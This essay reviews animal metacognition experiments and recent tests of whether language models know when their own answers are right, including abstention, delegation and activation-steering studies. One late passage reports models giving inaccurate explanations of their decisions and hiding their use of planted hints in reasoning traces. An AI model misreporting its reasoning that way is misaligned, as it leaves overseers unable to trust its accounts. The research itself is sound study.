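A student who skips an exam question because she can't remember the answer is monitoring her own memory. Animals can't tell us why they skip something, but in an *opt-out test* an experimenter lets them skip trials and checks whether they skip the ones they would have got wrong. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) lists what such a test needs. The animal must do a task that the experimenter can score, such as classifying tones, and must sometimes get it wrong. The animal must also have a second response, such as declining the trial, that correlates with its success or failure in the main task. Dolphins, monkeys and rats have all met these conditions, but Hampton points out that they could have done so in several ways, some of which involve no access to their own minds.

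### The dolphin's third paddle

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995. As Hampton describes it, a bottlenosed dolphin learned to press a left paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle after any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. It made more mistakes as the tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. Smith's group then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. People who did a similar task declined the same kinds of trials.

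Hampton gives three simpler explanations. The dolphin may have learned that tones just below 2,100 Hz seldom lead to a reward, and so avoided them. It also wavered between the paddles on hard trials, so it may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered. Finally, the responses may have competed, since an animal is more likely to do whatever else is available when neither of the main responses is strong.

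A later experiment by Smith's group (1998) rules out the first explanation. Monkeys saw a list of four random polygons and then a single polygon, and had to report whether it came from the list. Like people, they remembered the first and last polygons best, and they declined more often when the polygon came from the middle. The experimenters placed 101 polygons in the lists at random, so the monkeys couldn't have learned which ones to avoid. But one monkey, Baker, often declined when the polygon wasn't from the list, even though he was usually right when he answered those trials. Hampton suggests that Baker may have been slow to answer them and declined because of the delay.

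### Declining near the boundary

A very simple rule can produce opt-out results. Suppose a monkey has to say whether a box contains many dots or few. Each box gives it an impression $x$, which is positive if the box seems to have more dots than the boundary between "many" and "few", and negative if it seems to have fewer. Because perception is noisy, $x$ varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The monkey answers "many" if $x$ is above 0.5, answers "few" if $x$ is below −0.5, and declines if $x$ is in between.

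Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. For a box that really has many dots:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \Phi(0.5-\mu) - \Phi(-0.5-\mu)$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{forced}) = \Phi(\mu)$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\Phi(\mu-0.5)}{\Phi(\mu-0.5)+\Phi(-\mu-0.5)}$$

| Mean evidence | Declined | Right when forced to answer | Right when it accepts |
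|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 24% | 84% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 98% | 99% |

At a mean of 0.5, the monkey declines about 34 trials in 100. It would have got about 19 of these right and 15 wrong, which is much worse than its record on the rest, so its accuracy rises when it can leave them out. The monkey therefore shows both of the results that researchers usually look for. It declines more as the task gets harder, and it does better on trials it accepts than on trials it has to take. (At a mean of 0 declining doesn't help, because the evidence doesn't favor either answer.)

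But $x$ represents only the dots. The monkey in effect sorts boxes by how they look into "many", "few" and "in between" (the third response). It doesn't need to represent its own impression or the chance that its answer is wrong. The same arithmetic would apply to any system that can abstain, including a language model.

This rule accounts for the dolphin's behavior and that of monkeys in a similar task, where they judged how densely dots filled a display. It is more flexible than avoiding certain tones because it depends on how a tone seems on a particular trial. An animal following it can accept a tone on one trial and decline the same tone on another, and it will decline more often on trials where it would have made a mistake.

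### Rats that judge how long a noise lasts

Foote and Crystal (2007) tested rats with eight noises that lasted between 2 and 8 seconds. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, noises of up to 3.6 seconds counted as short and noises of at least 4.4 seconds as long. Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, explains the procedure. After each noise, a rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline it. If it took the test, it pressed one lever for "short" or another for "long" and got six food pellets for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. On a third of the trials, it could not decline. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long, and on these difficult noises they did worse when they could not decline than when they chose to take the test.

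The rats chose whether to decline before the levers appeared, so pressing a lever didn't compete with declining. But they had already heard the noise, so a rat could follow the simple rule and decline whenever a noise seemed to last about 4 seconds.

The evidence also comes from only some of the rats. A LessWrong post, *metacognition in the rat*, quotes the original paper as reporting that five rats took the test 97.8% of the time, which the researchers attributed to a failure to learn what the holes did. The post argues instead that declining earned three pellets, the same as the average for guessing between the two levers (half of six), so a rat with even a slight idea of the answer had no reason to decline unless it disliked risk. This seems right, so the five rats' behavior is weak evidence about whether they could monitor themselves. Foote's thesis gives the sure reward as three pellets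 in a diagram but one in the text, and if it was one, declining was an even worse choice.

#### A model without monitoring

Smith himself, with Beran, Couchman and Coutinho (2008), showed how such results could come from ordinary learning. In their model, a rat learns to press "short" after the shortest noise and "long" after the longest. Each tendency weakens as the noise differs more from the one the rat learned it with. Declining always earns a little food, so the tendency to decline has the same modest strength for every noise. The rat does whatever it has the strongest tendency to do, so it declines noises of middling length, for which the other two tendencies are weak.

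For example, number the noises from 1 to 8 and suppose that the tendency to press "short" has a strength of 1 for the first noise and halves with each step, while "long" does the same from the other end. If declining has a constant strength of 0.2, then:

| Noise | "Short" | "Long" | Decline | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Presses "short" |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Presses "short" |
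| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Declines |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | Declines |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Presses "long" |

If noises sometimes seem longer or shorter to the rat than they are, it will also be more accurate on the trials it accepts, even if it has learned nothing about its own accuracy. Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers should avoid rewarding the decline response or giving feedback after every trial, and should work out what simple models predict before claiming to have found metacognition.

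Foote designed her "play it again" test to answer this criticism. Instead of declining, a rat could choose to hear the noise again before classifying it. On some trials it had to hear the noise again. Foote reasoned that if rats know when they are in a poor state to judge, they will choose a repeat then, so they should do worse after chosen repeats than after forced ones. The rats showed this pattern on difficult noises, and her simulation of the response-strength model supported the conclusion that the pattern required metacognition.

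However, the boundary rule also predicts this pattern if a rat adds the evidence from both hearings. A rat chooses a repeat when its first impression is close to zero, so it has only the second to rely on. When it is forced to take a repeat, its first impression may already have been strong. With a mean of 0.5, the rule predicts 76% correct answers after forced repeats and 70% after chosen ones. Foote's result is therefore evidence against one simple model, but a slightly different first-order model can still explain it.

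#### Neurons that track confidence

Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) looked for a signal of confidence in the brains of rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odors and went left or right to indicate which was stronger. While the rats waited to learn whether they would get a reward, the researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps to evaluate outcomes. Some neurons fired differently after correct choices than after wrong ones, even when the mixture was the same and the rat had not yet received feedback. In another version, the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they did so more often when they were probably wrong.

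The signal differed between trials with the same mixture, so learning that certain mixtures are hard can't explain it. On correct trials the neurons indicated more confidence when the mixture was easier, but on errors they indicated less confidence when it was easier. This pattern may seem to require a rat to know it has made a mistake.

The distance of $x$ from the boundary follows the same pattern. As the mean evidence rises from 0 to 0.5 to 2, the average distance rises from 0.80 to 1.01 to 2.06 on correct trials and falls from 0.80 to 0.64 to 0.37 on errors. When the evidence strongly favors one answer, noise rarely pushes $x$ to the wrong side, and when it does, $x$ usually lands close to the boundary. Kepecs and colleagues used a model of this kind to explain their data.

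Their experiment is still better evidence for monitoring than the opt-out tests, because it found a signal that lasts after the choice and predicts whether the rat will keep waiting. But the signal could depend on how the rat made its decision without representing the decision. A model that takes a second reading of the evidence after the choice could also produce the signal.

### Choosing before the test appears

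Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a task in which no stimulus was close to a boundary. A monkey saw a picture on a touch screen and had to remember it during a delay. On two-thirds of the trials, it could then choose between taking a memory test and getting a guaranteed but less attractive reward. On the other trials, it had to take the test. The test showed the original picture along with three others, and the monkey got a peanut if it touched the original. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had to take it.

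The monkeys decided whether to take each test before they saw its pictures, so they couldn't have declined because the pictures looked confusing or because they hesitated between them. The pictures also changed every day. In two further experiments, the monkeys declined more often after longer delays, and they declined most of the time when they had been shown no picture to remember. Foote notes that they did this from the first session without a picture. Either result alone might be a reaction to the long delay or the missing picture itself, but neither cue explains why, after the same delay, they did better on the tests they chose to take.

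However, a monkey could respond to the strength of its memory. Suppose half of the pictures leave a strong trace and half leave a weak one, and the monkey picks the right picture 90% of the time when the trace is strong and 40% of the time when it is weak. It will then get 65% right on forced tests. If it accepts 80% of the tests when the trace is strong and 20% when it is weak, it will get 80% right on the tests it accepts. It could learn to do this because taking the test with a strong trace usually leads to a peanut.

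Even on this associative explanation, the monkey's choice depends on an internal state, because an observer who saw only the screen couldn't tell which pictures had left a strong trace. If choosing or declining the test counts as a report, then it shows privileged access. Hampton similarly says that a private assessment of memory may control behavior in the same way as a light does; an animal can learn to act on either. But the trace represents the picture, and a strong trace can make a monkey take the test without the monkey representing the trace, just as a loud bang can make someone jump more than a quiet one without their thinking about how they heard it.

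Hampton describes three ways monkeys might assess their memories. They might detect that some memory is present without knowing what it contains, try to recall the picture and respond to how vivid the memory is, or try to remember the occasion on which they saw it. Only the third comes close to thinking of oneself as having seen something. The monkeys might instead have noticed whether they were alert, perhaps from their posture, and learned to take tests only when they were. Hampton considers this unlikely because they also declined tests when there was no picture, so one would also have to assume that seeing a picture made them alert.

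Later studies have repeated the basic result. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) found that it holds across several changes to the task. Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys improved their accuracy by declining tests or looking at the picture again when their memory was poor. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memories either during the delay or once the test was in view. Some tasks favored keeping the picture in mind, and others recognizing it as familiar. Their judgments were accurate in all cases, but most accurate when a familiarity task was already in view. This makes sense if monkeys use whatever memory signals are available, since a picture can't seem familiar until it appears.

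#### Jays and shuffled cups

Birds have done less well. Pigeons failed several early opt-out tests, and crows could judge their memories after answering but not before. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, tested seven jays, which store food and must remember where. The experimenter hid a bird's favorite food under one of two red cups and shuffled them either once or three to four times. The bird could then lift one of the red cups or a blue cup that always covered its second favorite food.

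The jays opted out more often after long shuffles. Three birds opted out in more than 70% of these trials, and when they chose a red cup instead, they were right at least 80% of the time. Loconsole and colleagues argue that birds reacting only to the number of moves would have chosen at random when they didn't opt out. They conclude that at least these three birds were monitoring their own uncertainty.

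This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. There were no forced trials, so we don't know how accurate the three birds would have been without the blue cup. They may have been good at following the cups and also disliked long shuffles, in which case they would have opted out often and still chosen well. The accuracy figures also depend on very few trials. One bird, Dolci, faced 44 long shuffles and opted out of about 73% of them, so its 83% accuracy on the rest means 10 correct choices out of 12. The blue cup was also in view the whole time, so a bird that only weakly remembered where the food was may have chosen the blue cup because it could see it.

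However, the focus on three birds may understate the result. Loconsole and colleagues tested whether each bird opted out more than half of the time, but a bird that monitors its own uncertainty has no particular reason to do that. Comparing easy with difficult trials is more informative. Chinook's opt-out rate rose from 7% on easy trials to 43% on difficult ones, and Stuka's rose from 11% to 37%. Only Godot's hardly changed. Most of the jays therefore responded to the difficulty or to something correlated with it, such as the number of moves.

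### Betting, and transfer to a new task

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) asked monkeys to bet on answers they had already given. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes, a monkey saw six pictures, then nine, and had to touch the one of the nine that had been among the six. It then chose between two icons to earn tokens, which it could exchange for food. The risky icon earned three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while the safe icon always earned one. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, a risky bet earns $3p - 3(1-p)$ tokens on average, which is more than the safe bet earns only if $p$ is above two-thirds. The monkeys placed risky bets more often after correct answers than after errors.

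If a monkey bets after it answers, the two responses can't compete. But the monkey may still have the impression that led to its answer, so it could follow the boundary rule by betting high whenever $x$ had been far from zero.

Kornell, Son and Terrace report in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* that monkeys which had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks immediately bet successfully in a new perceptual task and in a memory task. A monkey can't use a rule about line length, for example, to decide when to bet on its memory of a picture, so the monkeys must have used something the tasks have in common.

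The monkeys could have used their response time as a cue. Hampton notes that they took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and that they tended to bet low after slow answers. A rule of betting low after a slow answer would work in every task. A monkey that followed this rule would be monitoring its own behavior, but an experimenter with a stopwatch could monitor it just as well. The monkeys could also have used a general signal that rises whenever two responses are almost equally strong, whether they depend on a perception or a memory. This would support a second-order account, but not the claim that the monkeys think of an answer as false. Betting low also falls short of Allen's test extended to judgments, which would require the monkeys to notice their badly placed bets and learn from them.

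#### Holding back feedback

Smith's group tried to rule out learned avoidance by delaying feedback. In one experiment (2006), a macaque received its rewards and penalties only after several trials, with all the rewards first, so it couldn't tell which answer had earned which outcome. It still declined the trials that were hard for it, which is difficult to explain as learned avoidance of particular stimuli that had led to penalties.

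The psychologist Mike Le Pelley (2012) replied that a simple simulated learner also comes to avoid the hardest trials under delayed feedback. A mistake lowers the total reward for a block of trials, so over many blocks, answering hard trials is associated with slightly lower totals, and the learner gradually becomes less likely to answer them. This shows that delayed feedback doesn't rule out learning from reward. But the simulation doesn't show that monkeys learn this way, and it doesn't explain why they can transfer their bets to a new task immediately.

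### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) tested whether children, chimpanzees and orangutans check where food is before choosing when they don't already know. They hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the subject and sometimes out of sight. The subject could choose only one tube, but could first bend down and look through them. Hampton reports that all three groups mostly looked when they hadn't seen where the food went and chose immediately when they had. Rhesus monkeys later did the same, while the results for capuchin monkeys were less clear.

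These tests need little training, which makes learned cues an unlikely explanation. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys had only one trial. Monkeys that had seen a person hide the food tended to go to the right place. Monkeys whose view was blocked tended to go to a spot from which they could check both possible hiding places. They could not have learned during the experiment that looking helps when one hasn't seen the food.

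But a monkey that knows where the food is will have a strong tendency to go there, while a monkey that doesn't know will have no such tendency to keep it from searching. An animal could therefore search whenever it wants food and has no representation of where the food is, without representing that it lacks one. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner that scans the room when its map has no entry for the charging station doesn't thereby represent its own ignorance.

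*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion. An animal may know *what* it doesn't know if it searches only when it lacks information, and in a way that suits the particular information it lacks. A monkey that knows where the food is but not whether a tool works should inspect the tool. General restlessness caused by doubt would not explain such a search. However, the monkey might want to find out whether the tool works without thinking about its own knowledge.

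Studies of rats have had mixed results. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023) found that rats looked behind them for information much more often in a task that required it than in one that didn't. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (2023) found no sign that rats sought information in advance, but it was a pilot study with four rats, too few to show that the species can't do so.

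The designs therefore exclude different explanations, and each leaves the animal something it could use without representing its own judgment:

| Design | Simpler explanations it makes unlikely | What could still guide the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Declining during the test | None | How close the stimulus seems to a boundary, wavering, or competing responses |
| Declining after hearing a noise but before the test | Wavering at the test and competing responses | How close the noise seemed to the boundary |
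| Declining a memory test before seeing it | Learned stimuli, wavering and competing responses | The strength of the memory |
| Betting after an answer, with transfer | Learned stimuli and competing responses | Slow answers, or a general signal of conflict or weak memory |
| Delayed feedback | Penalties for particular answers | Closeness to a boundary, or learning from total rewards |
| Looking into tubes | Learned stimuli and wavering | Having no representation of where the food is |

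### Does the animal represent its own uncertainty?

Carruthers thinks that none of these results requires an animal to represent its own mental states. In *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008), he argued that beliefs and desires come in different strengths, and that this is enough to explain what the animals do. A monkey may believe weakly that a box has many dots and almost as weakly that it has few, which gives it two plans of almost equal strength. Acting on whichever plan was stronger at that moment would be risky because perception is noisy, so Carruthers supposes that animals have a mechanism that holds back action and makes them look again. If that doesn't help, the animal becomes anxious and takes any available option that lets it avoid the choice, such as the decline response. On this account, being uncertain means having weak or conflicting beliefs, and the animal doesn't need a further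 belief that it is uncertain.

Carruthers's account explains a lot with few assumptions, and the boundary rule shows that accounts of this kind can reproduce the numerical results. But his account may not be entirely first-order. Some process has to compare the strengths of the two plans, and in doing so it evaluates first-order states, which is enough to make the account second-order as defined here. Carruthers can reply that the process only takes the strengths as input and doesn't represent them. That reply is reasonable, but it means he and his opponents agree about much of the mechanism and disagree about whether to call it metacognition.

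In reply to such criticisms, Smith and colleagues (2003) pointed out that people and monkeys decline the same trials in the same proportions, and that people say they do so because they feel unsure. Smith argues that it would be odd to explain the same pattern in completely different ways. Kant used the same kind of analogy against Descartes, and Smith's has the same weakness, since people might also decline because a stimulus looks intermediate and only afterwards describe this as feeling unsure.

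Smith's group reported better evidence in 2013. Four macaques classified displays as sparse or dense. Some also had an "uncertain" response, and others had a "middle" response that was correct for displays in between. Having to remember something at the same time made the monkeys use the "uncertain" response much less but hardly affected the "middle" response. If the monkeys had used "uncertain" simply as a label for displays of medium density, the memory task should have affected both responses in the same way. The result suggests that declining to classify a display takes effort that ordinary classification doesn't. This counts against the simplest boundary rule, although Carruthers could say that the effort goes into holding back one action and considering another.

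*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, describes a similar separation in the brain. Disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' confidence judgments but not their accuracy, so the process that produces confidence judgments is at least partly separate from the one that produces answers. This favors a second-order account, but a process that sets bets using only the strength of the evidence could also be separate and fail on its own.

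Hampton is more cautious than Smith. He distinguishes *public* mechanisms, which use information that someone else could also have, from *private* ones. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can both judge from your education. But to tell whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to remember it. In 2009 Hampton thought that public mechanisms might explain most or all of the animal results, and he accepted introspection only tentatively as the most likely explanation of his own results. Hampton (2019) concluded that some monkey behavior appears to be based on introspection of private mental states.

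Hampton argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his having thought of all the alternatives. He makes a good case that monkeys use private information about their memories. But "introspection" also suggests that a monkey examines its memory and finds it weak. The memory-strength account involves private information too, but it doesn't require the monkey to examine its memory.

#### Monitoring without concepts of mental states

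The philosopher Joëlle Proust takes a middle position in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), arguing that animals monitor their own thinking without needing concepts of mental states. While a creature tries to remember or perceive something, its brain produces cues about how the attempt is going, such as how quickly an answer comes or how strongly two answers compete. The brain compares these cues with what usually happens when such attempts succeed, which produces a feeling that makes the creature carry on, try harder or give up. People have such a feeling when a name is on the tip of their tongue, and they can act on it without first thinking "I have a memory of this name".

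Researchers often call this *procedural metacognition*, as opposed to the *metarepresentational* kind. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives the example of a rule to seek more information about anything that is hard to remember. An animal can follow this rule without representing it. The paper also shows why it is hard to sort cues into private and public ones. A chimpanzee that wavers between two options can feel its own movements, but an observer can see them too. Experiments suggest that such movements contribute to how confident people say they are. So an animal that declines because it has wavered may be doing something similar to what people do when they judge their own confidence.

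Proust's view fits the evidence well. It explains why monkeys can transfer their betting between tasks, since attempts to see and to remember can go badly in similar ways. It also explains how monkeys could succeed even if they can't think about what others believe. But Carruthers would say that the feelings concern the world or the actions available, and that calling them metacognitive adds nothing.

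The two views differ on what the signal is for. For Proust, it is for guiding the animal's own thinking, for example by prolonging an attempt to remember. If that is why brains came to have such a signal, Millikan's theory gives some reason to say that it represents how the attempt is going. It would then be a metarepresentation in the same modest sense as the temperature controller's, although Proust uses the word for something that requires concepts. But a feeling that an attempt is going badly doesn't distinguish a false judgment from a slow one or from no judgment at all.

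## Tests of whether language models know how good their own answers are

Unlike monkeys, language models can say how confident they are, so researchers could start by asking them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates were encouraging on a wide range of tasks, and they improved when a model first saw several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predicted probabilities were less reliable there.

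### Why good calibration isn't enough

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can achieve this by judging how hard a question looks, so calibration alone doesn't show self-knowledge.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions about capital cities and 50 about the winners of minor scientific prizes. It gets 45 of the capitals and 15 of the prize winners right. If it reports 90% confidence in every capital and 30% in every prize winner, it is perfectly calibrated. But it has not assessed any particular answer, and it is just as confident in a prize winner it made up as in one it remembered.

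Researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average. The model in the example scores 0.81, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either subject. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure from psychology that also corrects for how good the test-taker is at the task. A model that based its confidence on subject matter could still do well on that measure.

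To find out whether a model assesses its own answers, an experimenter therefore has to control for the difficulty of the questions or compare the model with an outside observer.

### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) took the first approach. The researchers adapted the opt-out tests that psychologists use with animals, and gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The right option is Michael Sugeno, and the wrong ones include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The researchers analyzed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, but left out a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

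In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options without writing any reasoning. The researchers rescaled the models' probabilities to make them well calibrated on another 1,000 questions, then used the probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence. In a separate run, they showed each model its own answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

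Phase 2 added an option to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in phase 1. To find out what led it to abstain, the researchers fitted this model:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

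Here $C$ is the phase 1 confidence and $D$ is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. With confidence as the only predictor, $\beta_0$ was 2.75 and $\beta_C$ was −4.87, which gives a predicted abstention rate of about 78% at a confidence of 0.3 and 16% at 0.9. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. But these coefficients put that point at 2.75/4.87, or 0.56, so the exact figure isn't very reliable.

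Confidence had about ten times the effect of measured difficulty, and far more effect than the availability of related text on Wikipedia or any feature the researchers extracted from the question's wording and topic. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o simply abstained on subjects it treats as hard. The controls are imperfect, however, because $D$ measures how hard a question is, which can differ from how hard it looks.

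Gemma's activations provide better evidence. At the end of the question, before the options, they carried almost no information about how confident Gemma would be, but just before the answer they carried a lot. So Gemma's confidence depended on how it processed the options, not just on the topic.

#### Steering confidence

In phase 3, the researchers altered Gemma's activations to test whether confidence causes it to answer or abstain. From the trials Gemma had answered correctly, they picked 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They averaged the activations in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added a small multiple of the difference to Gemma's activations while it worked on 500 other questions.

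Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when the researchers pushed it hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed it hardest toward high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed 67% of this effect to a shift in probability from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

This shows that the altered state guides what Gemma does, but it is less clear that the state represents confidence. The researchers chose the trials by the gap between answering and abstaining, so the direction they found may partly represent abstaining rather than confidence. The 67% figure is also less informative than it seems. Gemma chooses the most probable option, so moving probability from "abstain" to an answer is nearly the same as making it answer.

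In phase 4, the instructions told the models to answer only if they were more than $T$ percent sure, with $T$ running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often as $T$ rose and less often when its phase 1 confidence was high. But it was much more cautious than its instructions. With confidence in percent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly:

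$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

When it was 80% confident, it would abstain half the time even if the instructions required only 46% confidence to answer. Gemma hardly abstained at all at most thresholds under the original instructions. The researchers had another model write 20 new versions of the instructions and used the one that worked best, so Gemma's result shows what it can do under favorable wording.

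#### Two measures of confidence

The confidence that models stated in words correlated only weakly with their answer probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, the two measures together were better than either alone at predicting whether the model would abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues take this to suggest that abstaining depends on more than how strongly a model favors one answer. To state its confidence, a model has to evaluate its earlier answer, which fits a second-order account. But they say the result doesn't by itself establish such an account, and that confidence may be a direct by-product of producing the answer.

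This caution is right, because two noisy measures of a single first-order signal would give the same pattern. Suppose abstaining depends only on how strongly the model favors its best answer, and each measure reflects this strength with independent noise. If the variance of the noise is 1.5 times that of the strength, the two measures will correlate at 0.4. Each alone will explain 40% of the variation in strength, and both together will explain 57%. Each measure therefore improves the prediction of abstaining, even though the model in this example has no separate process for evaluating its answers. The phase 1 probabilities must be somewhat noisy in this way, since the models recompute their probabilities once they can abstain.

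The researchers can partly reply that Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted its stated confidence much better than its answer probabilities did. The activations therefore contain relevant information that the probabilities leave out. This might be an evaluation of the answer, or it might be more information about the question and its options.

### Handing questions to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests models through their choices instead of asking them about themselves, because what they say may only echo human writing. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers for the team as possible. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on.

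Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could compare its decisions with its earlier results. He controlled for how hard a question looks by removing the influence of its topic, length, required answer type and share of non-letter characters. For the science questions, he also used human ratings of difficulty. For models that returned probabilities, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

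After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the relationship was weak. Partial correlations were at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions (1 would be a perfect relationship). Using correctness to measure confidence makes this a strict test, because a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is high when several options are about equally likely, the correlation for the best model reached nearly 0.5.

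The surface cues often mattered at least as much as the model's own uncertainty, but nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation pointed the wrong way. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. These models seem to have relied on a general idea of which questions are hard, even where it didn't fit their own abilities. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better teammate, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

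As with the dolphin's third paddle, the model might delegate just because it doesn't strongly favor any answer. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first said only whether it would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but mostly remained. A first-order rule could still produce it, since the model had already seen the question and could delegate whenever no answer stood out. Foote and Crystal's rats were in a similar position when they chose before the levers appeared.

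The models' explanations were a poor guide to their decisions. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain its decisions, it gave its score on the earlier questions as 22% in one reply and 64% in another, though the prompt hadn't told it any score. It seems to have adjusted either the number or the decision to fit the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a related result: models used hints planted by experimenters but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

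#### A second chance

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it answered in the earlier test and learns that its answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. It has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. As a control, Ackerman told them that their response had been lost and that they should choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the model scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored lower.

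A model could also score well by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choices. For the models that returned probabilities, Ackerman checked whether they still beat chance on questions they had first got wrong, whether they tended to switch to their original second choice, and whether their probabilities became more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. This is fairly good evidence that they used information about their own likely answers. However, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first. Someone who could foresee their own answer should find it easiest to avoid one they were sure to give.

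### Comparing models with each other

A model might assess its answers well without knowing anything about itself in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this by asking 20 models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks, which covered facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then compared the models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, one that says it can solve a question should be more likely to get it right than one that says it can't.

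An invented example shows why this is a harder test than calibration. Models A and B answer 300 questions. They are equally accurate at each level of difficulty, but within a level, luck determines which questions each model gets right.

| Questions | A says it can | B says it can | A is right | B is right | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | Yes | Yes | 90 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
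| 100 medium | Yes | No | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 hard | No | No | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

Both models' predictions of whether they can solve a question follow its general difficulty, and A is just more confident than B. A is right on 75% of the questions it says it can solve and 20% of the others, and B is right on 90% and 40%, so each seems to know its limits. But they disagree only about the questions of medium difficulty, which only A says it can solve. On those questions, each model is right 24 times when the other is wrong, so A's greater confidence doesn't help to predict which of them will do better. A's replies also predict B's success exactly as well as its own.

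The real models had similar results. Moran and Whiting used a measure that is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they match perfectly. Its average was 0.037 for general knowledge and at most 0.072 for the mathematics benchmarks they report in detail.

Even these small values can come from differences in overall ability. If B in the example got only 40 of the medium questions right, A alone would be right on about 36 of them and B alone on about 16. A's boldness would then look justified, even if neither model could distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench, a set of competition problems.

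On MathBench, the relationship was strongest when one model had training in step-by-step reasoning and the other didn't. The reasoning models often solved the problem in their chain of thought before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting exclude this because they want to know whether a model can assess its ability without using it. That is reasonable to test, but requiring it for metacognition in general would be too strict, since it would also exclude Hampton's example of trying to recall a book title.

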